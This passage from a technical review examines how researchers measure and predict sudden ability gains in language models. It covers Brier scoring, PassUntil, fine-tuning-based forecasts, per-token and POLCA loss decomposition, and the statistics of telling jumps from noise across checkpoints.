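They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Performance still rose above chance only once the loss fell below about 2.2. This is good evidence that pass/fail scoring doesn't cause the flat stretch on those two exams.

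This result is weaker evidence of suddenness. Below a loss of 2.2 the scores climb gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. In the terms that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo introduced, the result supports unpredictability more than sharpness, because someone who had only the checkpoints above 2.2 would have seen no sign of the coming rise. Du and colleagues did not apply graded scores to the two sets of math problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there.

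The Brier score did fall somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why they don't count that as progress. On a four-option test where each letter is equally often correct, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore means only that the model has stopped being confident without reason. The score has to drop below 0.75 before it is evidence that the model can answer the questions.

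They apply the same reasoning to the 2023 check on LaMDA, in which the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The plotted values look too low for the usual formula, so they suspect that the researchers divided the score by the number of options. Uniform guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. By those baselines, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four plotted tasks, and the smaller ones improved smoothly only toward the level of a guess. The argument depends on a conjecture about the formula, but any Brier plot without a line for uniform guessing leaves readers unsure whether the models beat it.

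### Whether the answer format sets the threshold

A graded score can only measure what the test format allows a model to show. Small models have trouble picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which would keep any score computed from the letters near chance. This could explain why the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval remained under a graded score.

The practice experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues favour this explanation. The team reports that cases of emergence largely vanish after such practice, including cases that the choice of score cannot explain.

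*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model on the same set of facts throughout training, using several question formats. The model could complete a sentence with the fact, or fill in a blank, after 70,000 steps. It became competent at open questions at 85,000 steps and at lettered multiple choice at 99,000. Multiple choice with a negated question took until 868,000 steps, and the model learned to judge whether a statement was true only in a later stage of training. The point at which the model appears to acquire the skill therefore depends heavily on the question format. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), which adapted a model to Arabic, likewise concludes that the cloze format measures progress during pre-training more reliably than lettered multiple choice.

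But the format cannot easily explain all of Du and colleagues' results. GSM8K answers are numbers rather than letters, yet its threshold was also about 2.2. RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice prompts similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, because RACE supplies the passage containing the answer, whereas MMLU requires knowledge of many subjects. Difficulty and format may both contribute. Rescoring the same checkpoints on MMLU in the cloze format would show how much of the flat stretch is due to the lettered answers.

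### Equal loss, different abilities

Du and colleagues also proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Some later work supports the idea that loss matters more than size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small transformers of several sizes to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to resume a recalled sequence after fewer training examples, but all sizes learned it at about the same loss. Predictions of the next value after that improved at a somewhat higher loss, so two closely related parts of one skill had separate thresholds.

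Work by Elhady and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues summarise, shows that models with nearly equal loss can differ in ability. They continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text, with or without 20% English mixed in. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on new text in the target language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, the version with some English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the accuracy of the version without English never rose sharply.

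Within the first 2,000 steps, the version without English lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Its preference for correct over incorrect answers weakened almost immediately, but not enough to change its choices until around step 3,000. A comparison of correct and incorrect options, like the margin, therefore showed the problem earlier than accuracy did, while the loss on ordinary text did not show it.

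This limits Du and colleagues' rule but does not refute their experiment, because they compared models trained from scratch on the same mixture of text. The loss also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 does not apply to a model family that differs in either.

### Counting very rare successes

An ordinary test cannot distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, deal with this by asking the same question many times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers at random until $r$ of them are correct and records the number of attempts, $K$. The estimated success rate is

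$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and give up after about 100,000 attempts. Unlike edit distance, this method measures the outcome people care about and doesn't require deciding what partial credit means. It also counts every correct solution, while the loss covers only one reference answer. This matters for programming problems that many different programs can solve.

The estimate is too high on average when $r$ is this small. If the true success rate is one in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, the average value of $1/K$ is about seven times the true rate, because an early lucky success produces a very large estimate. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove this bias. If $r$ is 2 or more, $(r-1)/(K-1)$ is correct on average.

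To forecast larger models, Hu and colleagues use essentially the exact-match formula from the previous section, with the length of the answer absorbed into a constant $c$:

$$\text{PU}(N) \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the earlier $a$. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line:

$$\log(-\log \text{PU}) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the models up to 1.5 billion, and predicted the success rate of the largest. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% for the first series, and the actual rate was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. The other three forecasts had relative errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next, so these are short extrapolations. For problems that the small models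 never solved, the researchers used the loss on a reference solution to fill in the missing success rates.

On five of eight tasks that required the model to pick up an unusual rule from examples, the success rate rose increasingly faster than the formula predicts, so $\log(-\log \text{PU})$ curved downward from the straight line. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

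A chain of reasoning steps, often proposed as the reason for emergence, doesn't explain the shape of these five curves. If a task requires several steps in a row and the loss on each step follows its own power law, the total loss is the sum of those losses. The total falls quickly while the easy steps improve, but then the slowest step limits it, so progress slows relative to the straight line. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite.

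They suggest instead that the network contains more than one circuit for the task, and that the best one determines success. Suppose one circuit has a loss of $4N^{-0.1}$ and another $40N^{-1}$, with $N$ measured in multiples of the smallest model's size. At the smallest size, the first circuit succeeds 2% of the time and the second almost never. At ten times that size, the rates are 4% and 2%, and at a hundred times, they are 8% and 67%. A forecast based on the two smaller models would predict about 8% for the largest.

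A curve that assumes two circuits fitted the data better than the straight line, but it has more free constants, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues describe their test of the hypothesis as superficial and say that the true mechanism is unknown. Finding the circuits would require looking inside the network.

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because random guesses are right often enough to hide small improvements. Even on open-ended tasks, a tiny success rate may not indicate skill. The sum of two three-digit numbers has about 1,800 possible values, so a model that had learned only the range of possible sums could get about one in 1,800 right by chance. PassUntil would measure that rate accurately, but the rate would not show that the model had begun to learn addition.

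### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for signs of a coming rise by fine-tuning checkpoints of the open models OpenLLaMA 3B, 7B and 13B on examples of the task. Scores still stayed flat and then rose as the pre-training loss fell, but the rise began at a higher loss, and so in weaker models, than without fine-tuning. With more examples, it began at a still higher loss.

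They describe each curve as a flat line followed by a slope:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the pre-training loss, $B$ is the score at chance, $A$ is the steepness of the rise, and $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins. They let $E$ depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ come from fitting many fine-tuning runs. Setting $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then predicts when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

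The researchers used only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were at or near chance, to predict the loss at which the larger models' rise would begin. They did this for MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, and the best was within 0.003. To see how early the method would have worked, they then discarded the later checkpoints. They could still predict the rise from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

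The method is fragile. When Snell and colleagues left out only the last checkpoint, the error on CommonsenseQA grew from 0.003 to almost 1. They also compared different formulas for $E(D)$ on the same four tests, so they made their choice partly with hindsight. They acknowledge that a fourfold range is far short of the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve. Their one forecast beyond existing models is for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored near zero. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, but the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so no model in the family can test the forecast.

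When Snell and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by log-probability, the scores still stayed flat and then rose, which repeats the main result of Du and colleagues in a different model family. But the tests did not share a threshold in OpenLLaMA, where GSM8K began to improve at a loss of 1.98 and MMLU only at 1.81. The agreement between Du and colleagues' four tests at 2.2 may therefore have been a coincidence.

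Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the small model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one. On MMLU, giving five solved examples in the prompt instead of none did not move the threshold. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains extra input for the model and leaves its weights unchanged. Changing the weights did move it, even with the most restricted version of LoRA, a method that allows only simple corrections to them. A small correction may have been enough because the model already had the ability, or because it was close to learning the task. On MMLU, the model could have learned mainly how to choose an answer letter during fine-tuning.

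### What the shape of a graded curve leaves open

A steep graded curve can come from steady change inside the network, because probability is itself a steep function of the margin. With two options, the renormalised probability of the correct one is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose the margin $m$ rises at a constant rate from −6 to 6 during training. The probability rises from 0.002 to 0.12 in the first third of training, to 0.88 in the second, and to 0.998 in the last. The loss, $-\log r_c$, falls from 6.0 to 2.1 in the first third, to 0.13 in the second, and then levels off. For the same network, the plot of probability has a jump in the middle, the plot of loss has a steady fall followed by a plateau, and the plot of the margin is a straight line.

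Some transitions also appear in the loss, which makes them harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds still fell into separate clusters under a loss-based score. Xinran Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models memorised the facts only when biographies exceeded a critical share of the mixture; below that share, they memorised almost none, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred at a critical model size, and both transitions showed up in the loss on held-out data.

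Gu and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. Using that capacity on common web text first lowers the total loss most, so the network starts storing the biographies only when doing so would lower the loss more than using the same capacity on web text. If they are right, what the network stores does change abruptly. But the loss curve would look much the same if the network had instead acquired a new way of storing facts, so a steep curve in a graded score doesn't identify the change that caused it.

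Smooth curves can also mislead, because a network can change how it solves a task without any break in its score. In the example with two methods, the second overtakes the first at about 13 times the smallest model's size, where both succeed 4.5% of the time. Because the two methods are equally good at that point, the success rate has no step there, and most of the visible rise comes later, in models that already rely on the second method. The change is even easier to miss when the score is a loss averaged over thousands of tokens, only a few of which depend on the new method.

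## Splitting the average loss to find changes it hides

The average loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns each thing suddenly, because many sharp drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. A pass/fail score can cause the opposite error by making gradual improvement look sudden.

### How a hundred sharp drops make a gentle slope

Suppose a network learns 100 skills during 10,000 steps of training, and the loss on each skill follows an S-shaped curve:

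$$\ell_i(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(t-\tau_i)/50}}$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $\tau_i$ is the midpoint, the step at which the loss on skill $i$ has fallen by half. Each loss takes only 220 steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The midpoints are 100 steps apart, from step 50 to step 9,950. The table shows the skill whose midpoint is step 4,950.

| Step | Loss on this skill | Average loss on all 100 skills |
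|---|---|---|
| 4,750 | 0.98 | 0.525 |
| 4,850 | 0.88 | 0.515 |
| 4,950 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| 5,050 | 0.12 | 0.495 |
| 5,150 | 0.02 | 0.485 |

The network learns this skill almost completely in 400 steps, while the average loss falls by only 0.04. The average takes 8,000 steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and its slope stays within about 0.2% of a constant value except near the two ends. If there were only ten skills, learned 1,000 steps apart, the average would visibly fall like a staircase.

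The shape of the average therefore depends mostly on when the network learns each skill, and very little on how abruptly it learns them. A hundred skills that each improved steadily throughout training would give almost the same average as a hundred learned suddenly at times spread evenly across training. Since a smooth average doesn't show which of these happened, researchers have to measure the skills separately.

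Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 tasks and found that the loss on each one dropped suddenly, at its own time. In each task, the network must learn which two bits of a random string matter and determine whether they differ. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical task. The network generally learned the more frequent tasks first. Minniti and colleagues caution that they have not tested whether the same thing happens with natural language, where complex skills may develop gradually.

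### Following single tokens

The simplest remedy is to record the loss on each example, or on each token, at every checkpoint. In an early version of this, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens at each checkpoint, then used principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, to plot each training run as a path in two dimensions. A further step is to cluster tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes and timing, then read the tokens in each cluster and try to work out what they have in common.

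Loss curves for single tokens are noisy. *Rho-1* (2024) followed about 320,000 tokens while a small language model trained on mathematical text, and reports that the loss rose on 12% of them and kept fluctuating on many others. But Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked a million tokens through five training runs in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) and found that sudden rises and falls on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent from run to run, so not all of these changes are noise.

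Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tried to rebuild the average loss of a large model from its parts. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text and fitted an S-curve to the loss on each validation token:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{1 + e^{\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}$$

The constants are the final loss $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$, the size of the drop $\Delta_i$, its sharpness $\lambda_i$ and its midpoint $\tau_i$. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real validation loss. The researchers could also use the midpoints and a single shared curve shape to reproduce the rate at which the loss fell.

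This is weaker evidence of stepwise learning than the title suggests. An S-curve with a small $\lambda_i$ is almost a straight line, so it can also fit a gradual decline, and the average of the fits would still match. The midpoints do show the order in which a model learns examples. On a synthetic arithmetic task, this order was similar for two models trained on different mixtures of easy and hard problems, with a correlation of 0.87. That similarity doesn't show that the models learned each example suddenly, because a gradual curve also has a midpoint.

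Clustering by token has a further problem when one token depends on several skills. Minniti and colleagues show this with 32 tasks whose answers combine two bits, one specific to the task and one shared by all of them. The answer is 0 only if both bits are 1. A network that can compute neither bit does best by giving 1 a probability of three quarters, for a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute the task-specific bit, that bit determines the answer half the time and leaves even odds otherwise, so the loss is 0.5 bits. The loss on the task they highlight paused almost exactly there, then fell again when the network learned the shared bit.

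*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which proposed that networks learn in discrete units, borrows terms from genetics to call a token monogenic if it depends on one unit and polygenic if it depends on several. Most tokens in natural language improve at several model sizes, which suggests that they are polygenic. Ten units can form 1,023 combinations, each with its own curve, so clustering whole curves sorts tokens by combination instead of by unit. The resulting groups can be hard to interpret. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the units researchers recover after training often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

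### Splitting one token's loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, deal with this by splitting the loss on each token into several curves. Their method, POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), treats the network's weights as the coordinates of a point that moves during training, in a space with one dimension per weight. If learning a skill means moving in a particular direction, the change in loss due to that movement should reveal the skill, even when the token's loss also depends on other things.

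They first choose the directions. At one checkpoint, they find the direction in which the slope of the average training loss changes fastest, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At each later checkpoint, they add the direction of highest curvature at right angles to those already chosen. The weights often bounce back and forth along such directions without making progress, so they discard any direction along which the average loss rose overall.

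Next, they calculate how much of each token's loss change is due to movement along each direction. Between two checkpoints, let $m$ be the distance the weights moved along direction $b$, $s$ the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and $h$ its curvature. The contribution of $b$ is approximately

$$s\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,m^2$$

If the slope is −3, the movement 0.02 and the curvature 10, the contribution is −0.06 + 0.002, or −0.058. Adding up the contributions over training gives the token's projected loss along $b$:

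$$L_b(x,t) = \sum_{i<t} \left( s_i m_i + \tfrac{1}{2} h_i m_i^2 \right)$$

Here $x$ is the token and $i$ counts the intervals between checkpoints. The curve starts at zero and falls when movement along $b$ improves the prediction of that token.

They then cluster these curves separately for each direction, leaving out tokens whose projected loss rose. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, forms groups where many curves lie close together and sets aside the outliers. A token can belong to different groups along different directions, so several skills can show up in the same token.

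To date a breakthrough in a curve $f$, they use a formula from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which picks the step with the greatest acceleration:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \big( [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)] \big)$$

The formula subtracts the change over the previous $\Delta$ steps from the change over the next $\Delta$ steps and returns the $t$ at which the result is largest. This is where a rising score begins to rise, but where a falling loss stops falling. Suppose the loss is 2 up to step 1,000, 1 at step 1,100, and 0 from step 1,200 onwards. With $\Delta = 100$, the difference is −1 at step 1,000, 0 at step 1,100 and +1 at step 1,200, so the formula returns 1,200.

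Kangaslahti and colleagues say their formula gives the start of a breakthrough, but as written it gives the end for a projected loss. The difference matters because they call a breakthrough hidden if its average date within a cluster comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off, which happens at step 1,000 in their arithmetic experiment. A drop lasting from step 900 to step 1,100 would count as hidden if dated by its end, but not if dated by its start.

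### Carrying digits and placing commas

The arithmetic experiment used a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 5,000 answer digits from 1,250 held-out sums. For each digit, they knew its position in the answer and whether it received a carry. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, the thousands and tens digits receive a carry.

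Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position but not by carrying. At most 51% of the digits in any cluster received a carry, close to the 47% expected among randomly chosen tens and hundreds digits. POLCA's first direction also sorted digits by position, but its second produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits received a carry. In the purest cluster along any direction, 97% of the digits received one.

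These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this same task. They could also search 50 directions for a pure cluster, whereas the ordinary loss gives only one set of curves.

For the language experiment, the researchers trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Nobody knows the true list of skills, so they labelled clusters by parts of speech. A cluster got a simple label if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of its tokens, or at least 70% of the words at one of the three positions before them. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one such cluster. The researchers then refined the labels by hand.

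One cluster contained commas that close a parenthetical phrase, and another contained repeated line breaks. Along one direction, the projected loss on appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. The projected loss of some clusters changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens changed smoothly. Clustering the ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

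The language result is harder to judge than the arithmetic one. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label, so it is unclear how impressive 22 out of 26 is. The labels also describe the text in a cluster, which may differ from what the network learned about it.

### How much depends on the directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the arithmetic analysis with other ways of splitting the loss. The table shows each method's purest carry cluster and its share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough.

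| How they split the loss | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No split (ordinary loss) | 51% | 0% |
| By 50 of the largest individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| By random directions | 90% | 3% |
| By high-curvature directions, with checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
| By high-curvature directions (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Random directions identify carries nearly as well as the chosen ones. A likely reason is that digits with a carry pull the weights in similar ways, which shows up to some extent along almost any direction. If so, the clusters show that the network treats carrying as a distinct problem, but it could still have learned to carry gradually. But the hidden breakthroughs almost disappear with random directions.

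A breakthrough along one direction may not affect the network's answers. Suppose the weights move one unit along each of two directions, and the movement along the first lowers a token's loss by 0.5 while the movement along the second raises it by 0.5. Both projected curves jump, but the token's loss doesn't change. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, both contributions become zero, so the jumps vanish. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that the best choice of directions is an open question and that one high-curvature direction may mix several concepts.

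The approximations are another source of error. Calculating the curvature $h$ for every token takes a lot of computation, so the researchers estimate it from the curvature of the average loss. The estimate assumes that the average loss and each token's loss have the same directions of highest curvature, which they admit is unlikely. In a check on 400 tokens, the typical error was 0.145, but they don't give the typical size of the true values, so we can't tell whether the error is small.

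They also say that leaving out the curvature term barely changes the curves. The printed comparison lists a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987, which would mean the two sets of curves are almost unrelated. They probably swapped the two numbers, since a similarity of 0.99987 would support their claim. The 50 directions are also a tiny part of a space with 9 million dimensions, and the researchers do not report how much of the total change in loss these directions account for.

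### What a control on random data would have to show

Chance can't explain the carry clusters. Each cluster contains at least 150 digits, and a random group of that size would rarely include more than about 60% carries. The suddenness of the changes has no such baseline. Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, and the definition of a hidden breakthrough sets no minimum for how large that acceleration must be. In a curve of pure noise lasting 10,000 steps, that point could fall anywhere, with an average near step 5,000, so a cluster of such curves would count as a hidden breakthrough.

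The low figure for random directions is some evidence that the method doesn't find late breakthroughs everywhere. But the choice of directions could still favour late breakthroughs. If a direction has high curvature at step 6,000, the weights may well be bouncing back and forth along it around then, which could produce late movement in the curves without any new skill. Shuffling the checkpoints doesn't test for this, because it changes only the order in which the algorithm collects directions, not the training run.

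A better control would be to train the same network on sums with random answers, where there is nothing to learn beyond how often each digit occurs, and repeat the whole analysis. If about a third of the clusters still had hidden breakthroughs, the method would be producing them. If almost none did, the original 36% would be much stronger evidence that the network learned suddenly.

A control that takes less compute would keep the trained network but shift each token's projected curve by a random number of steps before clustering. This would preserve each curve's shape and noise but remove any shared timing. If the tokens change together, the original curves should form more and tighter clusters than the shifted ones. Kangaslahti and colleagues ran neither control.

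Even with good controls, splitting the loss could reveal only changes that affect it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn internal features before they suddenly master a task. As long as those features have little effect on the output, they barely change the loss on any token, however finely a researcher splits it.

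## Telling a jump from noise in a single training run

Even a curve of pure noise has a steepest point, so anyone who searches a training run for a jump will find one. To show that the jump is more than noise, a researcher needs a null model, a description of how the curve would look if no jump had happened. In that case, the score might stay flat apart from noise, or it might improve gradually. At best, the common statistics rule out a flat score, which shows that the score changed but not that it changed suddenly.

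### Where the noise comes from

A test covers only a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked. If a model would get a share $p$ of all such questions right, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is the typical distance between a model's score on $n$ questions and its true accuracy $p$. At 25% accuracy on 200 questions, it is 3.1 percentage points. A model that guesses among four options will therefore score between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time, so a rise from 22% to 29% could be noise.

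Two checkpoints are usually tested on the same questions, so they can be compared more precisely by counting only the questions whose result changed. If $b$ of the $n$ questions went from wrong to right and $c$ went from right to wrong, the standard error of the change in score is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Suppose the score on 200 questions rises from 25% to 33%, a net gain of 16 questions. A plot of accuracy shows only the net gain, but the standard error depends on how many questions changed. If the model gained 20 questions and lost 4, the standard error is 2.4 points and the rise is more than three times as large. If it gained 46 and lost 30, the standard error is 4.4 points and the rise could well be chance.

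The number of checkpoints also matters. If a model guessed afresh at each of the 154 checkpoints in a Pythia run, its best score on this test would be about 33%. An eight-point rise is therefore weak evidence when a researcher has picked it out of the whole run, even if it would be good evidence at a checkpoint chosen in advance.

Sampling more answers to each question doesn't make up for having few questions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes a test in which a model reads scattered facts about a historical figure and must work out who it is. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each question but had only five questions per figure. For one figure, accuracy on the harder questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each question is worth at least 20 points, so changes on just a few questions can produce a swing that large.

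The choice of prompt adds a separate error, which adding test questions will not reduce. A jump may only mark the point where the model starts to respond to one particular wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends varying the prompts and also removing the solved examples from them. If scores typically differ by 8 points from one set of solved examples to another, averaging over four sets leaves an error of 4 points.

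Scores also fluctuate because the weights keep moving and a checkpoint records them at a single moment. A researcher can estimate the size of these fluctuations from the scatter in the flat stretches before and after a jump. Smoothing the curve hides the scatter, but it also turns random noise into slow waves that look like trends, because neighbouring points share most of their data. If each plotted point is an average of five checkpoints, for example, neighbouring points have four in common.

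Smoothing also delays and widens real jumps. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, counted a run as having grokked only once its average test accuracy over 40 measurements, taken 25 steps apart, exceeded 98%. If accuracy leapt from near zero to 100% in one step, a single measurement from before the leap would hold the average at 97.5%, so the rule would date the leap nearly 1,000 steps late. This delay doesn't matter for deciding whether a run grokked, but the rule would be a poor way to measure how quickly it did.

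### What the checkpoints can resolve

The Pythia checkpoints are at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and then at every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A rise between two checkpoints could have taken any number of steps up to the gap between them, which is 256 for the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, and 1,000 for those at steps 100,000 and 101,000.

Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis makes late changes look more sudden than early ones that took just as long. A change from step 1,000 to step 2,000 spans 30% of the width of a tenfold interval on the axis. A change of the same size from step 100,000 to step 101,000 spans only 0.43%, so it looks about 70 times as steep, although both took 1,000 steps.

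Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report a change near the start of training in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They measured how the network's internal representations of documents were arranged at 19 checkpoints, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic axis. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of arrangements typical of trained models rose from almost zero to the vast majority. They interpret this as a phase transition.

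Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512. If the change took all 256 steps, it filled only 0.2% of the full run but lasted as long as all the training before it, so it would seem sudden only when compared with the full run. To find out how long it took, researchers would have to restart training from step 256, with the same data and optimiser settings, and save the weights every few steps.

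### Scoring a jump by its size

The index that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench is called the emergence score. For a series of scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is

$$E = \text{sign}(i_{\max} - i_{\min}) \cdot \frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}\left[(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

Here $i_{\max}$ and $i_{\min}$ are the positions of the highest and lowest scores. The index divides the total range by the size of a typical step and is positive if the highest score comes after the lowest. It was designed for series of model sizes, but the calculation works equally well on checkpoints. The table shows the index for four invented runs with ten checkpoints each.

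| Scores at the ten checkpoints (%) | What happened | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 26, 25, 26, 25, 40, 41, 40, 41, 40 | a lasting jump | 17 |
| 24, 26, 25, 26, 25, 40, 26, 25, 26, 25 | one outlying checkpoint | 16 |
| 24 to 40 in nine equal steps | steady improvement | 9 |
| 0 nine times, then 0.5 | one correct answer out of 200 | infinite |

A few large steps barely affect the median step, so a jump gets a high index. But a single odd checkpoint, with one large step away and another back, also barely affects the median, so it gets almost as high an index as a lasting change. If the score is exactly zero for most of the run, the median step is zero and one lucky answer makes the index infinite.

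The index has no null model, so no value counts as significant. Ten checkpoints of pure noise typically score about 3, with either sign. A straight line scores one less than the number of checkpoints, so the same steady improvement would score 9 with ten checkpoints and 99 with a hundred. The index is useful for ranking curves with the same number of points to choose which ones to inspect. Comparing the median score over several checkpoints on each side of a supposed jump would at least remove the outliers.

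### Fitting S-curves and locating change points

Another approach is to fit a curve with an adjustable midpoint and steepness. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, used

$$A(t) = b + a \cdot \text{erf}\big(s(t - t^*)\big)$$

where $A(t)$ is accuracy at time $t$, $b$ is the accuracy halfway up the rise, $a$ is half the height of the rise, $t^*$ is its midpoint and $s$ is its sharpness. The function erf is the same bell-curve area as in the linear student. The rise from 10% to 90% of its full height takes $1.8/s$ steps. Because the fit uses many checkpoints at once, a single noisy one has little influence on it.

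Miller and colleagues fitted the same curve to training accuracy and test accuracy to compare the delay in grokking with its sharpness. They did this for the linear student and for a small network that had to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. To lengthen the network's delay, they added random bits that did not affect the answer. In both settings, test accuracy rose more gradually in runs with a longer delay relative to training accuracy.

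The method assumes an S-shape, so it gives a midpoint and a sharpness for any data, even a straight line. A good fit doesn't establish an internal transition either. The linear student's S-curves come from a threshold in the score, and Miller and colleagues suggest that if grokking curves generally have this shape, a similar threshold may be the reason.

The fitted sharpness is also meaningless when the whole rise happens between two checkpoints. Suppose accuracy is 0% at step 2,000 and 100% at step 3,000. A curve that rises over about 450 steps and one that rises over 5 steps both fit, because their predictions differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point at every checkpoint. The fitting program will return some large value of $s$ that the data don't determine.

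The steepest fitted curves can be the least trustworthy. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from each layer of 12 language models, then fitted S-curves to their accuracy across layers. Of 504 fits, 116 reached the maximum steepness that Rahbar allowed. By Rahbar's formula, a curve that steep completes its rise within 0.015 of a layer, but accuracy can only be measured at whole layers. Many of these fits came from heavily corrupted inputs, where accuracy was near chance and the curve was mostly noise.

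Rahbar also shuffled the labels, which cut the average steepness from 113 to 12. This is good evidence that the classifiers read real information from the network, but shuffling would also destroy a gradual build-up, so the drop doesn't show that the information builds up abruptly.

Change-point algorithms don't assume an S-shape. They divide a series into segments and choose the division that minimises

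$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \text{misfit} \;+\; c \times (\text{number of changes})$$

The penalty $c$ stops the algorithm from splitting the series at every small fluctuation. In the most common version, the misfit is the sum of squared distances from each segment's average. The null model is then a constant level with independent noise, and steady improvement violates it just as a jump does. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, up to 10 has a misfit of 82.5 as one segment and a total misfit of 20 when split in the middle. Unless the penalty exceeds 62.5, the algorithm will report a change point even though the series is a straight line.

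Rahbar applied one such algorithm, PELT, to the average steepness at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the model with 410 million parameters, PELT placed a change at step 256, with the average rising from 40 to 66. But the checkpoints are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and step 256 is the middle one, so a gradual rise across the checkpoints would produce a split in the same place.

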